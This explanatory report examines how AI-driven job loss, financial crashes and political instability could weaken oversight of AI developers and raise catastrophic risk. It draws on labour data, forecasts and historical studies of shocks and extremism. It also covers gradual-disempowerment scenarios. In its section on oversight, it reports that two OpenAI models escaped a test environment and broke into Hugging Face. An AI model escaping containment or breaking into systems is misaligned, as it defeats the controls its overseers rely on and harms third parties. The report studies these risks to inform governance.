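# How economic and political instability during the AI transition could raise catastrophic risk

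## Why instability may be a catastrophic risk and not only a cost to welfare

Economic and political instability during the AI transition is a proposed risk factor for catastrophe, meaning that it would make the death or disempowerment of great numbers of people more likely without directly causing it. The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most economically valuable work. During it, many people may lose jobs, income or savings faster than they and their institutions can adjust (economic dislocation), and some countries may see riots, contested elections, coups or a rapid loss of democratic constraints (political instability). Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control. The cause could be AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, people who misuse AI, or a group that uses AI to seize power.

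Researchers often list instability and catastrophic risk from AI separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, has one entry for inequality and unemployment and another for reckless competition between AI developers, so it treats job loss as a separate harm. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), catastrophic risk arises when the capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, exceed existing governance and safeguards. That gap can open because models improve or because governance gets worse, and instability may make a country govern badly.

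Suppose that two countries, Norland and Westmark, each lose three million office jobs within two years, and that incomes fall by the same amount in both. Norland's government extends unemployment pay, loses a scheduled election and hands over power. The agency that inspects AI developers keeps its staff throughout, finds that an unreleased model could help an amateur make a pathogen, and orders the developer to hold it back. In Westmark, the governing coalition collapses, parliament passes no budget for seven months, and a third of the inspectors leave to work for the companies they used to inspect. A Westmark developer trains a similar model, and nobody outside the company tests it. Measured by lost wages, the two countries are equally badly off, and they would remain so unless a disaster happened. But Westmark's instability raises the chance of a disaster in both countries, because a pathogen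 would spread across the border.

### Risk factors and direct harms

The philosopher Toby Ord set out the idea of a risk factor in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole long-term potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) restates his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself, but can raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce our ability to respond to one. The second part of this definition covers weakened oversight. A wave of strikes, for example, can occupy the ministers who would have to deal with a dangerous AI model, even though the strikes don't create the model. Catastrophic AI risk is a broader category than existential risk because it includes mass death from which humanity would recover, but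 the same reasoning applies.

Ord took the idea partly from public health, where researchers count deaths by disease but also ask how many fewer people would fall ill if nobody smoked. He asks the same question about war between great powers. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that ruling out such a war would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century. Ord estimates the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points.

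In the same interview he named mass unemployment caused by AI as another risk factor. Governments might not know how to support citizens who no longer earn wages, distressed nations might try radical policies, and opportunistic politicians might demand them. He recalled the communist and totalitarian experiments of the twentieth century, and suggested that such pressures could leave humanity less able to confront particular risks. This was a conjecture made in conversation, and he did not quantify the effect or say which institutions would fail or how.

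Instability is a risk factor for catastrophe only if reducing it would lower the risk. Ord applies this test to war when he asks how far the total risk would fall if somebody removed the factor. If unrest and weak oversight both come from a state that was already failing, calming the unrest would achieve little. The test also answers the objection that the distinction between a risk and a risk factor is empty. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, points out that the two are symmetrical in probability theory. If a factor Y makes a catastrophe X more likely, so that Pr(X|Y) > Pr(X), then Pr(Y|X) > Pr(Y). This symmetry describes correlation, not the effect of an intervention. News of a catastrophe would make it more likely that riots had come before it, even though preventing the catastrophe would not have prevented the riots. The post also notes that one thing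 can be both a risk and a risk factor, as people often say of climate change. Some instability is both, such as a civil war in a country with nuclear weapons.

Others had already applied the concept to political breakdown. *The top X-factor EA neglects* (2022), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, did so for the United States, which is home to the leading centres of work on AI safety. The essay argues that an authoritarian American government would have reason to develop AI recklessly as a tool of repression and might ignore technical experts who warned against it. It also argues that a weakened United States would invite military competition with China, and that cooperation on AI safety would end. It puts the chance of destabilisation within ten years at 60%, but calls this a personal prediction. Most of the essay is about whether the United States will break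 down, with only a few lines on the consequences for AI. It also traces the breakdown to polarisation, whereas in the newer version of the argument AI causes the shock and is also the technology that somebody must control while the shock lasts.

### What oversight consists of

Governments and independent evaluators oversee AI developers by learning what they are building, setting rules, enforcing them and stopping dangerous activity. These tasks can fail separately, but the others depend on knowing what developers are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

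Controlling the risks from AI takes state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it has decided, which depends on staff, money, information and compliance. Rules need officials with the authority to write them and to revise them as the models change. Enforcement needs inspectors, lawyers and courts, and companies that expect to have to pay their fines. To stop a company, a government must be able to give an order that the company will obey at once. A European Commission spokesman claimed this power in September 2026, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Governments also need agreements with other countries, because a developer abroad can run the same risk. A government's promise to restrain its own companies gives other governments little reason to agree if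 they doubt that it will survive the year.

In December 2026, the EU's AI Office holds much of the formal power. Since August it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, though lawyers contest the reach of the EU AI Act (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The American testing body, CAISI, is a small division of the Commerce Department. Its officials now report informally to the White House, according to *AP sources* (PBS News 2026). Independent evaluators also test models, mostly by agreement with the developers.

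### Leicht's argument about timing

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025), Anton Leicht offers a reason why oversight might fail at the worst moment. His argument assumes that developers first build AI that can do essentially human-level economic work at scale, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), and that companies put it to wide use. Superintelligence, AI with superhuman abilities in long-term planning, research and innovation, comes later.

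He thinks the effects of superintelligence depend heavily on policy. Modern AI systems use so much computing power and electricity, and are so hard to hide, that a capable state can influence how developers align them with human aims, who builds them (private firms, governments or an international body), and whether anyone builds them at all. But nobody can settle that policy in advance, because until human-level AI is in wide use, politicians will not consider large enough proposals and experts will not see far enough ahead to draft good ones. The decisions therefore fall between the arrival of AGI and that of superintelligence.

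In that same interval Leicht expects human-level AI to upset the politics through which people would have to make them.

- Labour politics: AI agents that an employer can use as remote workers could displace a large share of white-collar staff, in every region at once. The losers would include young people and wealthy, politically well-represented groups, whose anger is hard to dismiss. The turmoil could end in radical measures, from crackdowns on AI to social spending that no government could sustain.
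- Geopolitics: countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and those that live by selling remote digital work could lose whole sectors. Once AI becomes central to security, a government that expects its rival to pull ahead has a motive to strike early. Leicht's precedents include Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914.
- Institutions: legislators who had trouble understanding social media companies would have to keep up with something much faster. They would hear alarms on every subject at once and could not easily tell which ones mattered.

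He compares the interval to the moment when engineers pour the concrete for a dam. His example is Italy's Vajont dam, where in the 1960s engineers under economic pressure ignored warning signs and thousands of people died. The dam itself held, but a landslide pushed the reservoir's water over it. He concludes that, since nobody yet knows the right policy for superintelligence, people who worry about it should work now on keeping the political system fit to choose one.

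Leicht says the argument holds only if the time between the widespread, disruptive use of AGI and the arrival of superintelligence is "non-negligible". He expects years, because companies take time to adopt new systems, researchers may need further breakthroughs, and data centres take time to build. If AI systems instead improved themselves to superintelligence within weeks, economic disruption would not have time to cause instability first. The argument also requires diffusion, the spread of existing AI through the economy, to happen before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. If companies adopted AI slowly while developers advanced quickly, very capable models could arrive when the labour market had barely changed, and oversight would face its hardest test under stable conditions.

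Whether unrest raises the risk of catastrophe depends on whether it overlaps with the critical window, the part of the transition period in which decisions about very capable AI are hard to reverse and mistakes could be catastrophic. This window need not coincide with Leicht's interval. It could open with a model well short of superintelligence, if that model put a biological weapon within reach of a small group. A country that had riots and recovered five years before the window opened might even be better prepared for it.

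Leicht's own premises also support a counterargument. He argues that the job losses that make politics erratic also make ambitious AI policy possible, because they force voters and politicians to pay attention. He thinks this receptiveness will allow both prudent and disastrous measures to pass. Which kind would prevail is an empirical question, and he relies on analogies to answer it.

### The chain from shock to catastrophe

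The argument has four steps. AI causes an economic shock, the shock causes political instability, the instability weakens oversight during the critical window, and weaker oversight lets through a catastrophe that working oversight would have caught. Any of these steps could fail. On the second step, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) cautions against treating political collapse as a simple result of economic change. German unemployment rose from under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, but it acted together with fiscal constraints, social conflict and an already vulnerable political order. The paper treats the slowness of institutions as one contributing factor.

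A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a chain behaves.

| Link | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| A severe economic shock occurs | 50% |
| Serious political instability follows, given the shock | 30% |
| Oversight weakens in the critical window, given the instability | 40% |
| Catastrophe, given weakened oversight | 10%, against 5% if oversight holds |

The first three figures multiply to 6%, so the chain of events reaches the overseers in 6 cases out of 100. In those cases, the risk of catastrophe rises by five percentage points. The chain therefore adds 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points, to a risk that would otherwise be 5%. Although the chain is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it is still a reason for precaution because so many people could die. If the catastrophe would kill one person in ten, or about 800 million people, this added risk corresponds to 2.4 million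 expected deaths, on top of any harm from the unemployment and unrest themselves.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the three probabilities and the five-point rise cuts the contribution to about 0.02 percentage points, while doubling them all raises it to 4.8, nearly as much as the entire original risk. These two estimates differ by a factor of 256, which is why the links need testing one at a time. The sign is also uncertain. If unrest were as likely to strengthen oversight as to weaken it, and changed the risk by the same amount either way, the contribution would be zero.

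A straight chain is also a simplification. A recession can cut an inspectorate's budget without causing any riots, and fear of AI may cause instability before any jobs are lost, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Jedlička (2026) makes this comparison in *Why do we need social singularity?* and argues that the most consequential disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology.

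Instead of following a single causal chain, *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) argues that AI will cause several distinct harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, the spread of biological weapons, and lower wages or higher unemployment. Bales argues that these harms will interact and do far more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the combined damage could be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He aims to show only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA's engineers examine how a mission might fail without believing that it will. He assumes that change stays slow enough for people to engage with it, which is close to Leicht's condition. His model is probably more realistic than the four-link chain because it includes interactions that the chain mostly leaves out. Those interactions also make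 it much harder to check, whereas each step in the chain can be compared with some historical record.

### Disempowerment without unrest

Job loss might also lead to catastrophe even without instability. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his warning that superhuman intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Many people on Twitter mocked the remark. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone, an AI policy researcher, asks whether job loss and the threat to humanity's existence are really so separate.

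She starts from gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis that Kulveit and colleagues put forward in 2025. Under this hypothesis, AI comes to do most cognitive work more efficiently than people can. Earlier machines moved workers from one kind of job to another, but AI could shrink the role of human labour altogether, and with it people's influence over the economy. AI systems would command a growing share of resources and make a growing share of decisions, and eventually the economy might no longer maintain the supply chains that people need to live. In politics, as Jedlička summarises the hypothesis, the state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, in which citizens no longer have a real part.

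Such a country could be calm, with elections held on time and AI inspectors who have money and staff, and its citizens could still lose influence because nobody needs their work. Better budgets for inspectors and a peaceful transfer of power would help Westmark, but they would not restore these citizens' bargaining power. Whittlestone notes that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, gives people money to live on within the present system but leaves open how they would keep any power in it. She suggests asking whether only humans should do certain jobs, for example in politics or infrastructure.

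Jedlička doubts that the drift would stay calm. In his view, these scenarios describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and they include feedback that reinforces the danger but none that slows it. People organise, resist and change their minds, as they have with earlier technologies. His objection is strongest against the harsher scenarios. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, describes a pathway in which displaced workers can no longer afford basic necessities, and people in that position seem unlikely to keep quiet. Disempowerment without unrest seems most likely where governments pay people enough that they have little reason to protest.

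## How job loss and financial shocks turn into political instability

By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate in November was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and the labour force had shrunk by about a million over the year. Employment fell slightly, from 163.8 million to 163.6 million. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes an economist who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job already have one, but Rainey writes that unemployment fell for the wrong reason. An ageing population also shrinks the labour force, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether AI played any part.

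Announced layoffs are an equally unclear signal. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of the drop came from government, where cuts were unusually heavy in 2025. But technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in 2025.

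Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the year's job cuts, or 21%, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial portal. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) put the share at 28% in November and reported that the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products. An employer's explanation is weak evidence, because investors would rather hear about automation than about falling sales. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not support the employers' explanation. Even if every attribution were correct, the cuts blamed on AI would amount to less than 0.1% of the labour force.

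Call centres are the clearest case of a whole occupation in decline. Worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to grow in step with other office work, but since the release of ChatGPT it has stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. Of the call-centre workers there who change jobs, only 10.8% move into better-paid roles such as technical support or software. Half move into other service, sales or clerical work, where most earn less than before. The Philippines depends on call centres more than most countries, yet its outsourcing industry is still adding jobs and employed about 1.9 million people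 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Economists have also compared occupations by their "exposure" to AI, roughly the share of their tasks that AI can do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. Younger workers are a partial exception. A group led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson tracks employment using records from the payroll company ADP. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the group found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by 10% in the least exposed. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

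The cause of falling employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations is in dispute. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet that found job postings in exposed occupations started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and attributed the fall to rising interest rates. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that the employment decline came mainly from fewer young people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, and much less from layoffs. This kind of loss attracts little political attention because nobody gets a dismissal letter, and a young person who has not started looking for work does not count as unemployed.

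*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no clear effect of AI on industry-wide payrolls through the first quarter of 2026. Established work shrank by 1.1 points more for each standard deviation of exposure to language models, but the standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper acknowledges that its result is equally consistent with AI having no effect on payrolls and with an effect that has not yet spread far enough to measure. There is also no agreed measure of exposure. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, counts five and finds that they disagree most about the jobs people most want to flag as exposed, such as telemarketers and tax preparers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

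### How large the shock could become

Forecasts vary far more than the data do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public about AI's effect on the American economy. The economists expected AI to be much better by 2030 but the economy to stay close to its usual trends. They reasoned that companies had taken decades to benefit from electricity and computers, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

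The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI by 2030 outperforms the best people at many tasks, can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and controls robots that can do nearly all household and factory work. The survey closed in February 2026, before the AI models of the last nine months came out. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected only 6% unemployment.

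Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years and eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The political scientist Andrew Hall presents this warning alongside the economists' forecasts in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). The table converts the unemployment rates into numbers of people, using the labour force of November 2026.

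| | Unemployment rate | People unemployed, out of 170.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 6.9 million |
| Economists' general forecast | about 5% | 8.5 million |
| Economists' forecast if AI progress is rapid | 6% | 10.2 million |
| Amodei's warning | 10–20% | 17–34 million |

The 6% unemployment forecast looks mild partly because the economists expect many people to stop looking for work. In the rapid scenario, they forecast that labour force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attribute roughly half of the decline by 2050 to AI. In today's population, the fall to 59.1% would mean almost ten million fewer people working or looking for work, about three times the rise in unemployment. Human Resources Director's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out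 of the work force* gives the economists' range for 2030 as 54.7% to 62.3%. The low end would mean about 22 million fewer people in the labour force, and the high end almost no change.

In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who has long doubted large claims for AI's productivity, says that AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. This is less alarming than 10% unemployment, since many displaced people find other work. Past predictions also give reason for caution. Anthropic cites an earlier estimate that companies could move about a quarter of American jobs abroad. Ten years later, most of the occupations considered vulnerable had grown healthily.

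In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The risks it names include large-scale job displacement. Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson, who have often disagreed about AI and productivity, both signed. The signatories agree that a very large shock is possible and that the economics profession is badly prepared for it. This is a weaker claim than Amodei's, and the statement does not forecast unemployment.

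### Why speed matters as much as the total

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek, one of the statement's organisers, as saying that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

The same number of job losses can cause far more unemployment if they come quickly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten million people in a country will lose their jobs to AI, and that employers and training schemes can find new work for one million of them a year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, people find new work as fast as jobs are lost, and no queue forms. If they come evenly over two years, eight million people are waiting for work at the end of the second year, and the queue takes another eight years to clear. In total, the ten million people spend 40 million years out of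 work.

A slow decline also lets an occupation shrink as older workers retire and younger people choose other work, so an employer may not have to lay anyone off. Very few workers retire within two years, so a decline that fast is more likely to require layoffs.

Governments also take time to respond. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots, divides the delay into three parts: the time until officials can see what is happening, the time until they act, and the time until help reaches the people affected. The first can be long because machines often take over tasks before they eliminate jobs. In a warehouse, robots may move the goods while people still pick and pack them, and employment statistics will show the same jobs as before. Hours and wages may fall for some time before anyone counts a layoff. If the three delays total four years, workers who lost their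 income in the first year will have voted in a national election before help arrives.

AI may also leave displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution took over manual tasks, and people moved up to work that required thought. As AI takes over that work too, there may be no higher-level work left for people to move to. Carvalho is deliberately exploring an extreme outcome and allows that AI may turn out to be an ordinary wave of automation. But if he is right, the queue in the example would clear much more slowly, because employers could hire fewer people each year.

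Even a slow shock can do political damage if it is concentrated in a few places. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016) that Chinese competition eliminated between 2 and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. That is about 200,000 a year in a workforce of about 150 million. But the losses fell heavily on towns that made furniture, clothing or toys, and they changed how those towns voted.

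### A crash in AI investment

AI could also damage the economy if it earns too little. Technology companies are spending very large sums on data centres, and borrowing much of the money, because they expect profits that AI has yet to deliver. The Bank of England has warned that debt-financed investment in AI could put financial stability at risk.

Some of the financing is circular. A chipmaker may invest in an AI developer, for example, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. Each company's accounts look healthy as long as the other can pay. If investors lost faith in the expected profits, a crash could spread beyond AI companies. Share prices would fall, and AI companies would find it harder to borrow. They would cancel data centres, putting construction workers and suppliers out of work. Some borrowers would default. If banks, pension funds and insurers had lent heavily, they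 would have less to lend to everyone else, and companies with no connection to AI would start laying people off. American manufacturing has gained 117,000 jobs since December 2025, and Rainey credits AI investment with part of its recent growth, so the first job losses would fall on workers whom AI had so far helped.

A financial crash could happen even if AI had not replaced any workers. It could come years before mass automation, or because mass automation failed to arrive on time. After such a crash, developers would probably have less money to train new models, and the critical window might open later, after the worst of the political trouble had passed. The most dangerous crash would ruin weaker companies and their lenders while one or two rich developers carried on.

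A crash tends to do more damage when the losses fall on lenders rather than shareholders. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, shareholders bore most of the losses. American unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of that year to 6.3% in mid-2003, but the banks stayed sound. In 2008 the banks were in danger, and the recession was far deeper. The borrowing that concerns the Bank of England therefore matters more for politics than the level of share prices.

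### What earlier shocks did to elections

*Going to Extremes* (Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, 2016) tests whether financial crises have political effects that other downturns lack. It compares politics before and after each systemic banking crisis, using the results of more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. After a crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by 30% on average, which would take a party from 10% of the vote to 13%. Governments lost seats and parliaments split into more parties, which made it harder to pass laws.

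The three economists did not find the same pattern after ordinary recessions, or after severe economic shocks that did not involve finance. They suggest that voters may excuse a recession as bad luck but blame a financial crisis on greed and favouritism, particularly when governments rescue the banks. Voters could see a crash in AI investment the same way. Most of the effects faded within ten years, but that could easily be longer than the critical window. The comparison does not prove that the crises caused the changes, because countries with weak governments may also be worse at supervising their banks.

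Studies of trade and robots come closer to isolating a cause, because they compare places or people within the same country. *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), by David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi, studied American elections from 2000 to 2016. It used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to pick out the part of the increase in American imports that came from China's own rise. Simply comparing towns more and less exposed to Chinese imports would mislead, because an industry may lose ground to imports when it is already failing for other reasons.

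Areas that faced more Chinese competition became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress and shifted towards the Republican candidate for president. In congressional elections, exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while exposed counties where minorities formed the majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same economists calculated that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for Hillary Clinton if Chinese imports had grown half as fast.

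*Political Machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) compared American local labour markets by their exposure to industrial robots. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher where exposure was greater, after accounting for trade, offshoring and other explanations. The paper estimates that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

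Both calculations can be correct even if the effect is small. Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so anything that moved one voter in a hundred would have changed the result. The studies are therefore better evidence that economic shocks move some votes than that they can transform a political system.

Comparisons between regions can also miss part of the effect, because automation creates winners and losers within the same town. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig therefore studied individuals in 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015, in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). They estimated each person's exposure from the jobs that person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They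 did not rely on people's current jobs because a worker already displaced by a robot might now be driving a van. People with higher exposure supported the radical right more, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigration, fear of losing status and cultural traditionalism.

All the studies of trade and robots have two limits as evidence about AI. First, they compare more exposed people or places with less exposed ones. If AI hit every region and most occupations at once, as Leicht expects in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, the total effect might be much larger than these comparisons suggest, because nearly everybody would know someone who had lost a job. Second, the workers they studied were mostly in manufacturing. Nobody knows whether accountants and programmers would turn to the same parties, to different ones, or to lobbying, for which they are better equipped. The unemployment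 rate for Americans over 25 with a degree was 2.4% in November 2026, so there is little to observe yet.

### From votes to violence and breakdown

A country can remain politically stable when people change how they vote. If angry workers vote out a government at a scheduled election, as in the imaginary Norland, oversight can continue. A radical party that takes office may weaken or strengthen oversight, depending on its aims. Fewer studies have measured riots, violence or the breakdown of democracy than changes in voting.

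Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, who studied unrest as well as votes, found that on average, after financial crises, anti-government demonstrations nearly tripled, violent riots doubled and general strikes rose by about a third. Riots are rare in rich democracies, so their number may still be small after doubling.

*Austerity and Anarchy* (Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2020) found a similar connection between unrest and cuts in public spending in European countries from 1919 to 2008. When governments cut more, there were more riots, demonstrations, strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions. Falling incomes did not explain most of this. Cuts were less likely to lead to unrest where parliaments and courts placed more constraints on the executive. If AI puts millions of office workers out of work, a government that loses their income tax may have to cut its budget in the middle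 of the shock.

Weimar Germany is the most commonly cited case, where an economic crisis was followed by the end of democracy and then by mass murder. The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, as unemployment climbed to six million. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority in parliament, so from 1930 he cut spending and raised taxes by emergency decree.

*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner, McKee and Stuckler, 2021) compared about a thousand districts and a hundred cities across four German elections between 1930 and 1933. The Nazis did better in places hit harder by Chancellor Brüning's austerity measures. An earlier version of the paper estimated that each standard deviation of austerity added two to five percentage points to the Nazi vote share. To rule out other local differences, the paper also compared neighbouring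 districts on either side of a state border. Districts with high unemployment tended to give more votes to the Communists. The Nazis' gains from austerity may instead have come from people who still had something to lose, such as shopkeepers and civil servants facing higher taxes and lower salaries.

*Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (Doerr, Gissler, Peydró and Voth, 2022) examines Germany's banking crisis of 1931. Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, collapsed that July. The paper traces which cities and firms had depended on the bank, and finds that Nazi votes rose more in the cities that its failure hit hardest, especially where antisemitism had a long history. Danatbank's head was Jewish, and Nazi propaganda used this. After the Nazis took power, pogroms and deportations were also more frequent in the places that the banking crisis had affected. The shock and the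 older hatred reinforced each other, so the same bank failure in a country without that history might have had a much weaker effect.

Even in Germany, the end of democracy depended on a decision by a few powerful men as well as on votes. The economic crisis had made the Nazis the largest party and had accustomed the country to rule by decree, but the party's share of the vote fell to 33% in November 1932. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor two months later, after conservative politicians had persuaded him that they could control the new government.

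Unemployment in the United States was about 25% in 1933, but the country kept its constitution. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (2013), by Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke, compared many countries between the wars and found that the Depression helped right-wing extremists most where democracy was young, where an extremist party already existed and where small parties could easily enter parliament. Long periods of decline mattered more than a single bad year. On this evidence, a severe shock raises the risk of political breakdown mainly in countries that were already vulnerable. Whether economic shocks from AI lead to catastrophe would then depend on how vulnerable the countries that host the leading AI developers are.

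### Hall's threshold for a backlash

Hall makes a concrete prediction about when AI will change American politics. He distinguishes anxiety, which is already common, from backlash, which he defines as demands for specific, punitive policies. Writing in May 2026, he saw no backlash. In a recent poll, at most 1% of Americans had named AI as the most important issue. State legislators were proposing modest bills on issues such as worker surveillance, but none that addressed the job displacement AI companies were predicting.

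He predicts that the backlash will begin when unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. He derives the two-point threshold from recent estimates that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party in presidential elections by about one point. A two-point rise would therefore lower it by about two points, which would have turned Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. A rise of five or six points, as in the Great Recession, would probably lead to a landslide defeat.

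Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary" and says that he is speculating. It marks the point at which unemployment could decide a close election, and his calculation does not consider riots or the survival of institutions. A two-point rise from November's 4.0% would bring unemployment to 6% and put another 3.4 million people out of work. The median economist in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects the same 6% rate if AI progress is rapid. The economists give perhaps a one-in-seven chance to that scenario, which would only just meet Hall's first condition. Amodei's lowest figure implies a rise in unemployment three times as large.

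The second condition, blame, may matter more than the first. Unemployment rose by more than two percentage points after the dot-com crash, but Americans did not turn against the internet. People can blame AI only if they believe it took the jobs, and neither governments nor companies can yet measure well how many it has taken. Without good measurements, people may rely on what employers say. When insurers and consumer goods companies attribute layoffs to AI, they supply the story Hall has in mind, even if the real reason is weak demand.

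The unemployment rate may also be the wrong number to watch. It could stay below 6% even if millions of people stop looking for work after losing their jobs, or never start looking. Voters would still notice. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that downturns shift far more votes than job losses alone can explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later offered the explanation that people judge the national economy by what happens to neighbours, friends and others like themselves. A voter with a secure job may change her vote because her son can't find his first job.

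All these estimates come from recessions, when employment and output fall together. Hall's main worry is that AI could bring rapid growth and mass job loss at the same time, which he calls "jobless prosperity". There is no large example of this in modern American history, though Chinese competition destroyed jobs on a much smaller scale while the economy grew. The closest match is the Industrial Revolution, when politics took most of a century to adjust, through Chartism (the British workers' movement for the vote), trade unions, socialist parties and several revolutions or near-revolutions.

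Economic growth could make the politics either easier or harder. In the 1930s Brüning cut spending because his government was running out of money. A government with a booming economy could afford to support people who had lost their jobs, which would remove one of the causes of unrest identified in the studies of austerity. But Hall points out that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had also hurt the financial elite. In a boom, the rich would have lost nothing and would have more resources to resist similar reforms. In the survey's rapid scenario, the richest tenth of Americans hold 75% of the country's wealth by 2030 and 80% by 2050, a share they last had in 1939. Voters may wait out a recession they expect to end, but people whose work is no longer needed in a growing economy have much less reason to be patient.

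## Elite overproduction: the theory, its record and its application to AI

Unemployed people can stay angry for years without threatening a government, because anger alone doesn't give them leaders or an organisation. Structural-demographic theory is an attempt to explain when they gain both. According to the theory, hardship creates the discontent, people who failed to get the positions they wanted become the leaders, and a state short of money and trust fails to contain them. The theory's best-known idea is elite overproduction, which occurs when more people seek positions of status and power than there are positions. AI could worsen the shortage by taking over the work of lawyers, analysts and other graduates.

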